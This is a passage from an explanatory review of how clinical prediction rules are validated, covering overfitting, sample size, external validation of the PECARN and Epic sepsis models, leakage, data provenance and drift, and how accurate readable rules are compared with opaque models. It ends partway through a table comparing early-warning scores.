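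Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured this loss on a larger problem, using a program that silences false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. They looked among 885 combinations of settings for one that gave 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms were real. When they chose and checked the settings on the same 1,555 alarms, correcting for having tested all 885 combinations, they found an acceptable one in 11 of 15 runs. When they chose the settings on one part of those alarms and checked them on the rest, they found one in only 1 of 15 runs.

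The second check was harder partly because it had about half as many alarms, but the number of candidates also mattered. When Syed and Yasaei used the first part of the data to shorten the list, 8 of 15 runs passed. A hospital learning a rule can apply this by trying fewer candidates and setting aside some patients for a single check of the final rule.

### Small changes in the records, different rules

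The algorithm learns a new rule in each of the ten splits, so a test over all ten does not check any one rule. The rules can differ a great deal, even though any two training sets share four-fifths of their patients on average. In the heart disease table, the coverage of the solver's rule had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across the training sets. A fixed rule's coverage would have varied by only about one point, so the solver must have found quite different rules.

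The average test precision of 80.0% therefore describes the method of learning rules. A hospital would use a single rule, perhaps learned from all 297 patients, and that rule would not have been evaluated in any of the ten tests.

Rules change this easily because many candidates have almost the same score. Two of them tied on the hepatitis training data. Adding or removing one patient can then change which rule scores highest, and an exact solver returns that rule however small its lead.

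Prediction models that estimate a risk have the same problem. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, found that models developed from small datasets often give considerably different risks when the data change, and they recommend that researchers always check for this. A study of deep vein thrombosis, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found that models with similar overall performance can give the same person very different predictions. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on which of these models the hospital adopted.

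The usual check is to draw many random samples from the records, repeat the whole search for rules on each, and count how often a given patient gets the same answer. This requires computing time but no extra patients.

### Ranking rules by their lower bounds

A search can favor stable rules from the start instead of leaving stability to be checked afterwards. A simple way is to rank rules by the lower end of the confidence interval for their precision. A rule that is right about 9 of 9 patients then scores 66%, and one that is right about 45 of 46 scores 88%, so the broader rule ranks higher despite its one error.

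Huyut and Velichko (2026), in *Stability-Bound Binary Rule Search*, search for rules in records of 303 heart patients and of 615 people who were either blood donors or patients with liver disease from hepatitis C. They first turn each measurement into yes-or-no columns with fixed ranges, such as "age 55 to 64", so the search cannot choose a cut-off that happens to fit the data by chance. They set aside 30% of the patients for validation and repeat the search on random samples of the rest, the development data. Then they pool the best rules and calculate each one's Matthews correlation, which measures how well predictions agree with outcomes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They rank the rules by combining the lower 95% bounds of this correlation on the development and validation data.

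The top rule for heart disease had a correlation of 0.71 on the development data and 0.73 on the validation data. For hepatitis C, the figures were 0.75 and 0.84. The validation figures are not an independent check, because they helped to choose the top rules and no untouched test data remained. A rule that did well on the validation data by chance would rank higher, which may be why both top rules did better there than on the development data. The bounds on the correlation are also not corrected for the number of candidate rules, and they don't bound precision.

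Each of Huyut and Velichko's rules is a small look-up table, although they describe the rules as conditions joined by "and". Four yes-or-no columns have 16 possible combinations, and the program assigns each combination a prediction of disease or no disease, so there are 65,536 possible tables for any four columns. The heart data have about 40 such columns, which gives roughly six billion candidate rules with four columns, though many of them give identical predictions.

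This also affects how a doctor should read the results. The top hepatitis C rule lists two ranges for alkaline phosphatase (a liver enzyme), 55 to 80 and 80 or more. Nobody can meet both, so a doctor who read the rule as an ordinary if-then statement would never apply it.

### How many patients are enough

Current guidance on sample size is for models that estimate a risk, mostly by regression, but it gives a rough idea of how many patients are needed to learn a rule. A researcher enters the number of predictors, the share of patients with the outcome and the model's expected performance into a formula, which gives the smallest number of patients that should keep overfitting within a set limit. Overfitting is usually measured by the calibration slope, for which a common target is 0.9. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as they should be and lower when they are too spread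 out.

Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, show that a sample size calculated in advance can be far too small. For their model, which predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care from six measurements, the advance calculation gave 342 patients. They then added patients 100 at a time and rebuilt the model at each step. With 300 patients the calibration slope was only 0.78, and reaching 0.9 required 1,100. Stable predictions for individual patients required about 1,800.

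The gap arose mainly because Legha and colleagues had taken the expected performance from an earlier study, and the measurements turned out to predict kidney injury less well than that. With the true performance, the formula would have given 994.

Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, point out that the standard sample size formulas ensure target performance only on average, so the one model a research team develops may fall well below it. The risk is greatest when there are few predictors, because the formulas then allow a small sample. The paper proposes choosing a sample size that gives, for example, an 80% chance of an acceptable calibration slope.

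*Machine learning prediction of 1-year mortality in older patients with heart failure* gives an example closer to the thoracic surgery table, since 17.9% of its patients died within a year. For its 77 predictors, the formula required 7,309 patients and 1,309 deaths, or about 95 patients and 17 deaths per predictor. At that rate, the 16 columns of the thoracic surgery table would need about 1,500 patients and 270 deaths, if they predict death about as well as those 77 predictors. The table has 470 patients and 70 deaths.

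A rule search probably needs more than this, because it has to choose which columns to use and where to put the cut-offs, as well as what regression does, which is estimate a weight for each predictor. Pavlou and colleagues warn that sample-size formulas for regression do not apply to methods such as random forests, which may need far larger samples. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, a review of machine-learning models for cancer.

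Checking a finished rule also takes many patients, and Riley and colleagues, in a series on model evaluation, warn that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. Low coverage raises the number needed, because only covered patients count towards a rule's precision. The solver's heart disease rules covered 18% of test patients, so a hospital would need about 400 new patients, more than the whole table contains, to find 72 whom such a rule covers. A single wrong prediction among the 72 would put the lower end of the interval below 95%.

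## Whether a rule holds in another hospital

Testing a rule on more patients from the same table gives a more exact figure for its precision, but only at the hospital the table came from. A random split gives the training and test data the same doctors, equipment and treatments, so a rule that depends on any of these will still pass. If the thoracic surgery centre in Wroclaw had a breathing meter that read 10% too high, a cut-off of 3 litres learned there would really mean about 2.7 litres. The rule would work equally well on the training and test data, but it would cover different patients at a hospital with an accurate meter. To find a fault like this, researchers need external validation, which tests the finished rule on patients from another place or time.

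A hospital's practices can become conditions of a rule. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, learned five rules from 9,737 patients at one Dutch hospital. The rules estimate a patient's chance of returning to intensive care within a week of leaving it, which was about 7% overall. One rule gives a 13% chance to patients whose potassium was measured at least six times in the first day, whatever the results, unless they came in after heart or chest surgery. Yang and colleagues suggest that frequent measurement reflects a doctor's worry about an unstable patient, which may well be true in their hospital. But at a hospital that routinely measures potassium every four hours, nearly every patient would meet the condition.

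Another rule counts platelet tests. Together, the two rules cover 61% of the training patients. The test patients were a random fifth of admissions to the same hospital, so the test could not show how well the rules would work under a different routine.

A rule can also fail at another hospital simply because the hospital reports a test in different units. The hepatitis table includes prothrombin time, a clotting test, and *Hepatitis Domain* lists typical values from 10 to 90 without giving a unit. These are almost certainly percentages of normal clotting activity, where a low value is a bad sign. Many laboratories instead report the test in seconds, where about 9 to 13 is normal and a high value is a bad sign. If a rule learned from this table required a value below 40, nearly everyone at a hospital that uses seconds would meet it.

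### Patients lost to missing values

Hong and Chen deleted the 75 of 155 patients in the hepatitis table who had a missing value. Subtracting their counts from those in the original documentation gives the outcomes of those 75 patients.

| | Patients | Died | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 155 | 32 | 21% |
| Kept | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| Deleted | 75 | 19 | 25% |

The deletion removed 59% of the patients who died but only 46% of those who survived. It also made survival look easier to predict, because the survival rate rose from 79% to 84%. A gap in death rates this large between two groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, so it does not prove that the deleted patients were sicker. Still, if a rule was tested only on the remaining 80 patients, there is no evidence that it works for patients like those deleted.

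Of the 75 deleted patients, 67 had no clotting result, and nobody recorded why. Some patients may have died before the test, or some doctors may not have ordered it. Hong and Chen could have deleted the clotting column instead and kept up to 126 patients, but they would have lost a measurement that matters in liver disease. Under the same policy, they deleted 185 of 400 patients from a kidney disease table and 69 of 131 from a table of heart ultrasound results.

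Yang and colleagues replaced most missing values with the column's average and added columns marking which values had been missing. This keeps every patient in the data, but a rule can then cover people for no medical reason. All patients without a clotting test would get the same value and fall on the same side of any cut-off for that test. The added columns help an algorithm distinguish these patients, but a rule that uses those columns still depends on which tests a hospital orders.

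### Findings that arrive too late

A table made after patients have gone home can include facts that nobody knew when the decision had to be made. A rule that uses those facts will look accurate but be useless at the bedside. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage.

The best-known medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software. Several times an hour, it scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers measured the model's AUC, which is how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

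The model's AUC was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only those from before the first order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a warning after that point adds little. The scores probably reflected signs of that suspicion in the record.

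The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, does better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the AUC fell by only one to three points when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, had more mixed results at another health system. Excluding predictions made after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. Excluding those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 89% to 75%.

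Whether a finding comes too late depends on the decision. Two of Yang and colleagues' five rules use a patient's highest or average result over the whole stay in intensive care, which a doctor has when deciding whether to discharge the patient but not on the first day.

### Outcomes taken from paperwork

The outcome column can also be wrong, or at least measure something other than the disease. Epic built the first version of its model to predict sepsis as recorded in billing codes. An early critic of the model, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, called this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

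There is no single correct alternative. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They ran the second version of the model silently, so its scores could not affect anyone's care.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 89% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 85% |
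| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 94% |

The base rate more than doubles from the strictest definition to the loosest, although the patients are the same. A rule's precision would change with the base rate, so a hospital can't compare the precision it measures with a published figure unless both use the same definition.

Sepsis-3 also counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues point out that this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If a model flagged a patient whose sepsis every doctor had missed, the researchers would have to count that as a false alarm, even though a warning would have helped most in that case.

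### Old tables and tables of unknown origin

The hepatitis patients fell ill no later than 1983, when Gong published a result on them. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, and drugs now cure most people who have it. A rule that predicted death accurately in 1983 would reflect the treatments of that time as well as the disease. The heart-disease table is nearly as old, but there are also neglected tables from Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach. These would allow a rough external check of any rule learned from the Cleveland table, provided they record the columns that the rule uses.

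Some newer tables come with even less information about their origins. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to analyse it. Neither dataset came with any information about who the patients were or where they were treated. Gibson, White and colleagues found 124 published papers that used one or the other, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

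QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study, reports that journals had retracted seven of the papers by July 2026. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, Gibson also told Kaggle that the data might be synthetic, and Kaggle replied that the datasets broke none of its policies. If someone invented the records, a rule learned from them could pass every test on rows held back from training and still be unrelated to stroke in real patients.

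Gibson and colleagues judged the datasets against TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report, among other things, where and when they collected the data, which patients were eligible, how they measured the findings and the outcome, and how they handled missing values. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the items about origin. Gibson's team chose these datasets because their origin was unclear, so the scores don't show how well papers usually comply. The team is now studying how many prediction models rely on data of unknown origin.

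The hepatitis table, whose source is also unknown, would not do much better. This matters less when researchers only want to compare algorithms, as Hong and Chen do, but it would matter a great deal if a hospital wanted to use the resulting rule.

A paper can report everything on the checklist and still describe a poor study. PROBAST+AI, a companion tool from 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a model's design or testing is likely to have distorted its results. Its questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome, and the analysis. For example, reviewers consider whether each predictor would be available when a doctor uses the model, and whether the outcome's definition includes any of the predictors. The first Epic model raises both concerns because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and the Sepsis-3 definition requires them.

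### The PECARN rule for injured children

The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments, published a rule in 2013 for children who have had a blow to the abdomen. It identifies children who are very unlikely to have an internal injury that needs urgent treatment, so that doctors can spare them a CT scan and its radiation. The rule places a child in this group if the child has none of seven findings: bruising or a seat-belt mark on the abdomen, reduced consciousness (below 14 on the 15-point Glasgow Coma Scale), abdominal tenderness, abdominal pain, injury to the chest wall, weak breath sounds, and vomiting.

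Three later studies tested the PECARN rule on other children. Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, used existing data from a network of children's surgeons. Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, enrolled new patients and checked each child against the rule before anyone saw a scan result. Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, applied it to old hospital records in Hong Kong.

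| | Original study | Surgeons' data | New patients | Hong Kong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 12,044 | 2,188 | 7,542 | 483 |
| Hospitals | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Serious injuries flagged | 197 of 203 | 60 of 62 | 145 of 145 | 13 of 13 |
| Specificity | 42.5% | 44% | 47% | 97% |

The strongest evidence comes from the study of new patients, in which the rule cleared 3,488 children (46%) and none of them had a serious injury. A random group of that size would have included about 67 children with such an injury. Holmes and colleagues also tested PECARN's two rules for head injuries on 19,999 children. Those rules flagged 210 of the 212 important brain injuries, and neither of the two children they missed needed surgery.

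However, all six hospitals had dedicated children's emergency departments that saw many injuries, according to the study's protocol, *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*. A doctor at a small general hospital examines far fewer injured children and may miss a tender abdomen more often. Holmes also led the original study, so another test would add more if an unconnected group ran it.

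Kornblith and colleagues asked whether researchers could have predicted this success before paying for a large trial. They used five other methods to build new models from part of the original data, then checked each model on the rest. Three findings recurred and mattered across the models: abdominal bruising or a seat-belt mark, reduced consciousness, and tenderness. The work took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

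In the surgeons' data, those three findings alone flagged all 60 of the injuries that the full rule did. In the original data, however, they would have missed 11 seriously injured children whom the full rule caught. At that rate, the other four findings should have caught about three of the 62 injured children in the surgeons' data, and the chance of their catching none is only about 3%. The two groups of children therefore probably differed. Nearly half of those in the surgeons' data had been in motor vehicle crashes, compared with a third in the original study. A hospital can't know in advance which group its patients will resemble, so it should keep all seven findings.

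In the re-analysis, a decision tree flagged 95% of serious injuries in the data used to build it but 84% in the held-back part, and a model built from random forests fell from 98% to 71%. Both also did worse than the steadier models in the surgeons' data, so these drops were an early warning. A hospital or research team can check a model against held-back data before recruiting any new patients, although a model that passes could still fail elsewhere.

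### How charts changed the rule in Hong Kong

Tsang and colleagues don't believe the PECARN rule's 97% specificity in Hong Kong, which would make the rule far better there than where it was developed. They think doctors often left minor signs, such as a small bruise or a single episode of vomiting, out of the notes. The researchers counted any sign missing from the notes as absent, so the rule cleared children who would have had a positive finding if someone had examined them with the rule in mind.

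Their calculation also leaves out 13 children who had at least one of the findings but no abdominal scan. Including them lowers the specificity to 94%, which is still implausibly high. Their printed list of the seven findings omits tenderness, one of the three that mattered most in Kornblith and colleagues' analysis. Unless the omission is only an error in the text, they tested a different rule.

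The rule cleared no child with a serious abdominal injury, but only 13 children in the sample had one. A hospital that programmed the rule to run automatically on its records would repeat the Hong Kong method. It would scan fewer children than PECARN intended, with no good evidence that the extra children it cleared were safe. The rule's wording would be the same as in the trials, but a finding left blank in the notes would be counted as absent without a doctor's examination to confirm it.

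### The Epic model in four health systems

Epic's sepsis model has transferred less well to other hospitals. The company built the first version from more than 400,000 hospital visits at three health systems and advertised an AUC of 76% to 83%. In 2021, researchers in Michigan found an AUC of 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model had raised an alert for 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

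The second version is an opaque boosted-tree model that each health system adjusts to its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 visits at four American health systems as the model went into use. For each system, they found the score above which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
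| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Base rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems. But a threshold chosen at one hospital could perform badly at another. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would set off more false alarms at Emory. The model did worse at the two systems that were single university hospitals, where sepsis tended to develop later in the stay and patients had more complicated illnesses.

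The last row of the table leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, not 60%. Readers can work this out only because Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and published the exclusions.

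Every site had adjusted the model, so the study tested four local versions and not the one that Epic ships. This is weaker evidence than the PECARN trials provide, because every hospital in those trials applied the same seven findings. A fifth hospital therefore has to run its own test. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

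### Why a fixed cut-off goes stale

A rule can pass external validation and later stop working because patients, equipment or treatment change, which is called drift. In Hong Kong, the emergency department got its own CT scanner in 2009 and the hospital added a much faster one in 2013, so doctors' reasons for ordering a scan probably changed partway through the records. Yang and colleagues left out intensive care admissions from 2020 onwards because of COVID-19. This made the training data more consistent, but it also means their rules are based on a period that ended before anyone could use them. Dutta and colleagues checked the Epic model for drift week by week and found none, though they had less than six months of data.

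A rule with a fixed cut-off is easy to check and correct in another hospital. Anyone with access to the records can list the patients it covered last year and count how many had the predicted outcome. If its precision has fallen, the hospital can publish the new figure or try a different cut-off, which is a single number. Correcting a boosted tree model usually means rescaling its scores or retraining it.

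If a laboratory buys an analyser that reads bilirubin slightly higher, a rule that requires 5.94 or more will start to cover healthier patients, because its cut-off stays the same. The rule's text won't show the change, so someone has to keep counting the patients it covers.

The count can also mislead once doctors act on the rule. Suppose a rule flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and that care saves half of them. The rule's precision falls from 40% to 20%, although it picks out the same patients as before. A hospital that mistook this for drift and changed the cut-off might withdraw care from the people it was saving. Acting on a rule can also make its precision look higher. Wong and colleagues note that doctors who see a sepsis alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, which makes more of the flagged patients meet the definition of sepsis. They found no change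 in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the new model, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one for years.

Counting outcomes is also slow for uncommon operations. The centre in Wroclaw recorded 470 lung resections in five years, or about 94 a year, and Hong and Chen's rule would cover roughly 23 of those patients. If its precision fell from 95% to 85%, two or three more of them would die each year, a rise that is hard to distinguish from chance. Staff would also have to wait a year after each operation, because the outcome is survival at one year.

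## How accurate rules are compared with opaque predictors

How much accuracy a hospital gives up by requiring a readable model depends on the data and on the kind of readable model. A short rule usually loses more accuracy than a longer sum of terms that a person can still check. A readable model is not always less accurate than an opaque one, though people often assume it is. Where it is less accurate, a hospital that insists on readability will get more patients wrong.

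### Small public tables

On the Cleveland heart-disease table, Antony and colleagues report 86% accuracy for their rule set and 85% for a random forest. The table has 303 patients, so a difference of one percentage point is about three people. Suppose the researchers had tested both models on all 303 patients, and exactly one of the two models was correct for 31 of them. The rule set would be correct for 17 of those patients and the forest for the other 14. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 72% of the time. A real test uses only part of the table, so chance has an even larger effect on the result.

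A small dataset can't establish that a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one. If two models disagree on a tenth of patients and one is truly three percentage points more accurate, a researcher needs nearly 900 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole heart-disease dataset has about a third as many patients.

The rule set matches or beats the forest on eight of the twelve datasets in Antony and colleagues' printed figures, though they count seven. The forest leads by two or three points on the other four. Luck is unlikely to explain its leads on telescope signals and census incomes, because those datasets have about 19,000 and 33,000 records. But the rule set ties with the forest on both Alzheimer's datasets, at 74% and 87%, and each has more than 100,000 records. These ties are much better evidence for rules than the one-point lead on heart disease.

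The comparison may still overstate how well the rules perform against opaque predictors. Antony and colleagues don't report how accurate the boosted trees behind their rules were, and the forest's limit of seven tests per tree probably lowers its accuracy most on the large tables.

In *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) split every numerical column at its median, selected up to ten of the resulting yes-or-no columns, and found the formula that made the fewest training errors with them. For hepatitis, their formulas used fewer than three columns on average and were 80.7% accurate, compared with 78.2% for a random forest and 79.0% for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

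Predicting survival for everyone in the full hepatitis table is 79% accurate, so none of the three methods had clearly learned who would die. The test sets were also tiny. Five of the ten splits produced the same formula, based on albumin, bilirubin and a tissue examination, and its accuracy ranged from 61.5% (8 of 13 correct) to 92.3% (12 of 13). With 13 patients, each prediction changes accuracy by almost eight percentage points. The formula's lead over XGBoost is equivalent to about two patients in the whole table.

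The same researchers found that one of their formulas was 73.2% accurate on a table of 111,762 road accidents, while the opaque models averaged 83.2%. Part of this gap may come from splitting every numeric column at its median, which discards a lot of information, rather than from the shortness of the formula.

### What translation costs

When Lotfian Delouee and colleagues translated their transformer's heart-disease rules into clinical terms, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.985 to 0.717. They label this average AUROC, another name for AUC, and it does equal the AUC when a model can give only two answers. A model that outputs a risk can also rank patients within each answer, which usually raises its AUC, so a rule's 0.717 is not comparable with the AUC of a whole model.

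The 0.985 is hard to believe, so the drop may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. A score of 0.985 implies about one error among 61 test patients, on a dataset where other methods are right about 80 to 90% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would do that well by luck only about once in 260 tests. All four versions of the transformer scored about the same, but they shared one split of the data, so they aren't four separate confirmations. Someone should repeat the experiment on other splits before treating 0.985 as the accuracy that a doctor gives up.

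The translated rule, with only two conditions, is also a weak example of a readable model. Antony and colleagues' full rule set was 86% accurate on the same table. A fairer comparison for the translation is the 0.675 scored by rules that an ordinary decision tree learned directly from the clinical measurements. Translation beat the direct rules on five of six tables. The exception was a table of blood fats in adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare nerve disease, where the direct rules scored 0.986 and the translated ones 0.862. When one or two measurements are nearly enough to make the diagnosis, deriving a rule through a neural network can make it worse.

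### Rules written by language models

Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training part of the heart-disease table and asked each once for a short list of if-then rules. Claude's rules correctly classified 80.3% of the 61 test patients, and GPT-4o's correctly classified 70.5%. Six ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a random forest, scored between 86.9% and 90.2%. Claude's rules made four to six more errors than the classifiers, and GPT-4o's made ten to twelve more.

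The gap for GPT-4o is probably real, but the researchers can't have tested the classifiers and the rules on the same patients with the same labels. The published recall figures imply that 29 patients had the outcome in the test of the classifiers and 33 in the test of the rules.

The labels also look reversed. One of GPT-4o's rules predicts no heart disease when ST depression is above 2, which is normally a sign of disease. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a copy of the table in which 1 means "no disease". Reversing every label doesn't change accuracy, but a doctor who followed the printed rules would reassure sick patients and investigate healthy ones.

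Xu and colleagues used newer language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither paper covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. A better language model may well write better rules, but Xu and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting didn't reliably help. It lowered the average F1 on both datasets for one of the two DeepSeek models they tried.

The main comparison used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the rules. The table below gives accuracy on test sets of 1,000 people, half of whom had the outcome, so guessing would score 50%.

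| Model | Critical care, 1,000 training patients | Critical care, 3,000 | Depression, 1,000 training patients | Depression, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 76.9% | 75.2% | 63.3% | 67.1% |
| LightGBM | 76.2% | 74.9% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 76.5% | 73.9% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| CORELS rule list | 71.2% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| Language model's program | 70.8% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

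Xu and colleagues describe their programs as comparable to the best methods, but this claim rests mostly on F1. On a balanced test set, a model that predicts every patient will have the outcome gets an F1 of 0.667. The language model's programs for depression never scored above 0.623 at any training set size.

The programs compared best with other methods when there was very little training data. With ten training patients in critical care, the language model's program was 64.1% accurate, and no other method exceeded 58.2%. The language model's medical knowledge presumably supplied what ten records could not show. With 50 patients, two other readable models were more accurate than the program.

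The programs also performed better when one outcome was up to 50 times as common as the other in the training data. Most of the other methods then predicted the common outcome for nearly everyone. However, Xu and colleagues kept those methods' cut-off at a probability of 50% and did not correct for the imbalance. Moving the cut-off, a routine step, might have removed much of the programs' advantage.

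### Short rules and additive models

The explainable boosting machine in the table is an additive model, which means it predicts a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions. For each measurement, it learns a curve that shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and it may add small grids for pairs of measurements that act together. A doctor can inspect every curve, but adding up dozens of contributions by hand takes far longer than checking a rule with three conditions.

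With 1,000 training patients, the additive model was within half a point of the boosted trees on both tasks. The rule list was about three points behind the best model on depression and almost six behind on critical care. In a ward with patients like those in the critical-care test set, that gap would mean about 60 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients.

An additive model can give a little weight to each of many findings, but a short rule must leave most of them out. It also treats everyone on the same side of a cut-off alike. CORELS is also limited to yes-or-no conditions that someone must prepare in advance, and poorly placed cut-offs could explain some of its loss of accuracy.

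With 3,000 training patients, even the additive model fell 3.6 points behind LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, on depression. That task uses measurements of many substances in the blood, and the boosted trees probably picked up combinations that the additive model could not represent.

### Large records and tabular foundation models

The largest direct test comes from Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used 442,067 responses to an American telephone survey to predict who had ever been told they had had a heart attack. The task is therefore to find past cases rather than forecast new ones. The respondents were not hospital patients, and the survey could not include people who had died of a heart attack.

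The researchers included two tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones. A user gives the network a table of patients with known outcomes and the data for a new patient, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training.

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 84.40% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 84.39% |
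| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 84.30% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 84.30% |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 84.05% |
| TabPFN v2 | Tabular foundation model | 83.95% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided before the test to treat differences of less than half a point as unimportant. By that standard, the additive model was statistically equivalent to eight of the nine other models. The ninth, TabPFN v2, did slightly worse than the additive model, probably because it worked from samples of 10,000 people, while TabICL had all 265,240 training records. Every model lost less than 0.2 points when applied unchanged to the following year's survey of 430,755 people.

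The choice of columns mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding two columns, for a past angina diagnosis and a chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about five points. This is leakage, since doctors often record both because they already know the patient has heart disease. If a researcher gave those columns only to the opaque model, it would look much more accurate than the transparent ones, but only because of the leakage.

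The additive model did at least as well as XGBoost, but neither was very accurate. At the chosen cut-off, the additive model found 85% of the people with a past heart attack, with a specificity of 68%. At a base rate of 5.7%, that gives a precision of about 14%.

Newer foundation models have at most a small lead on medical tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) reports average AUCs on eight clinical tables, ranging from 270 heart patients to 30,000 intensive-care patients. TabFM, released in 2026, had 91.4%, TabICL 91.2%, XGBoost 91.1% and TabPFN-3, the latest TabPFN, 90.8%. The researchers gave the foundation models at most 3,000 training records, so these figures probably understate their performance with a large hospital's data. Even with that limit, TabFM led XGBoost by about two points on two of the four general collections of tables.

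Cannistraci and Vogt didn't test a readable model, but *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression, which is readable, with TabPFN on nine clinical tables. On eight of them, logistic regression was ahead or no more than 1.6 points behind. On the ninth, a kidney table, its AUC was 68.8% and TabPFN's was 81.8%, a gap that a hospital could not have predicted from the other eight results.

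Thirteen points is too much to give up lightly, but the kidney result doesn't show that an opaque model is necessary. Logistic regression assumes that risk steadily rises or falls with each measurement. If both low and high values of a blood test are dangerous, it will miss the pattern, while an additive model or a pair of rules could capture it. The hospital would need to try those before concluding that it had to use TabPFN.

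*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) similarly found that foundation models were catching up with XGBoost on emergency and critical-care records, but that more complex models were not consistently more accurate. Medical researchers are adopting foundation models anyway. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model's technical report, lists uses of the TabPFN family from detecting pancreatic cancer to telling apart complicated spinal infections.

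### A bedside score against commercial products

Hospitals choose between rules and opaque predictors when they buy an early-warning system, which is used to detect patients whose condition is getting worse. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2, is a public British score that a nurse can work out at the bedside. Patients get points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness, and for needing extra oxygen.

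*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared it with three commercial products on 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals. Each system had to predict which patients would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

| System | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 89.5% |
| NEWS2 | Public points score | 83.1% |
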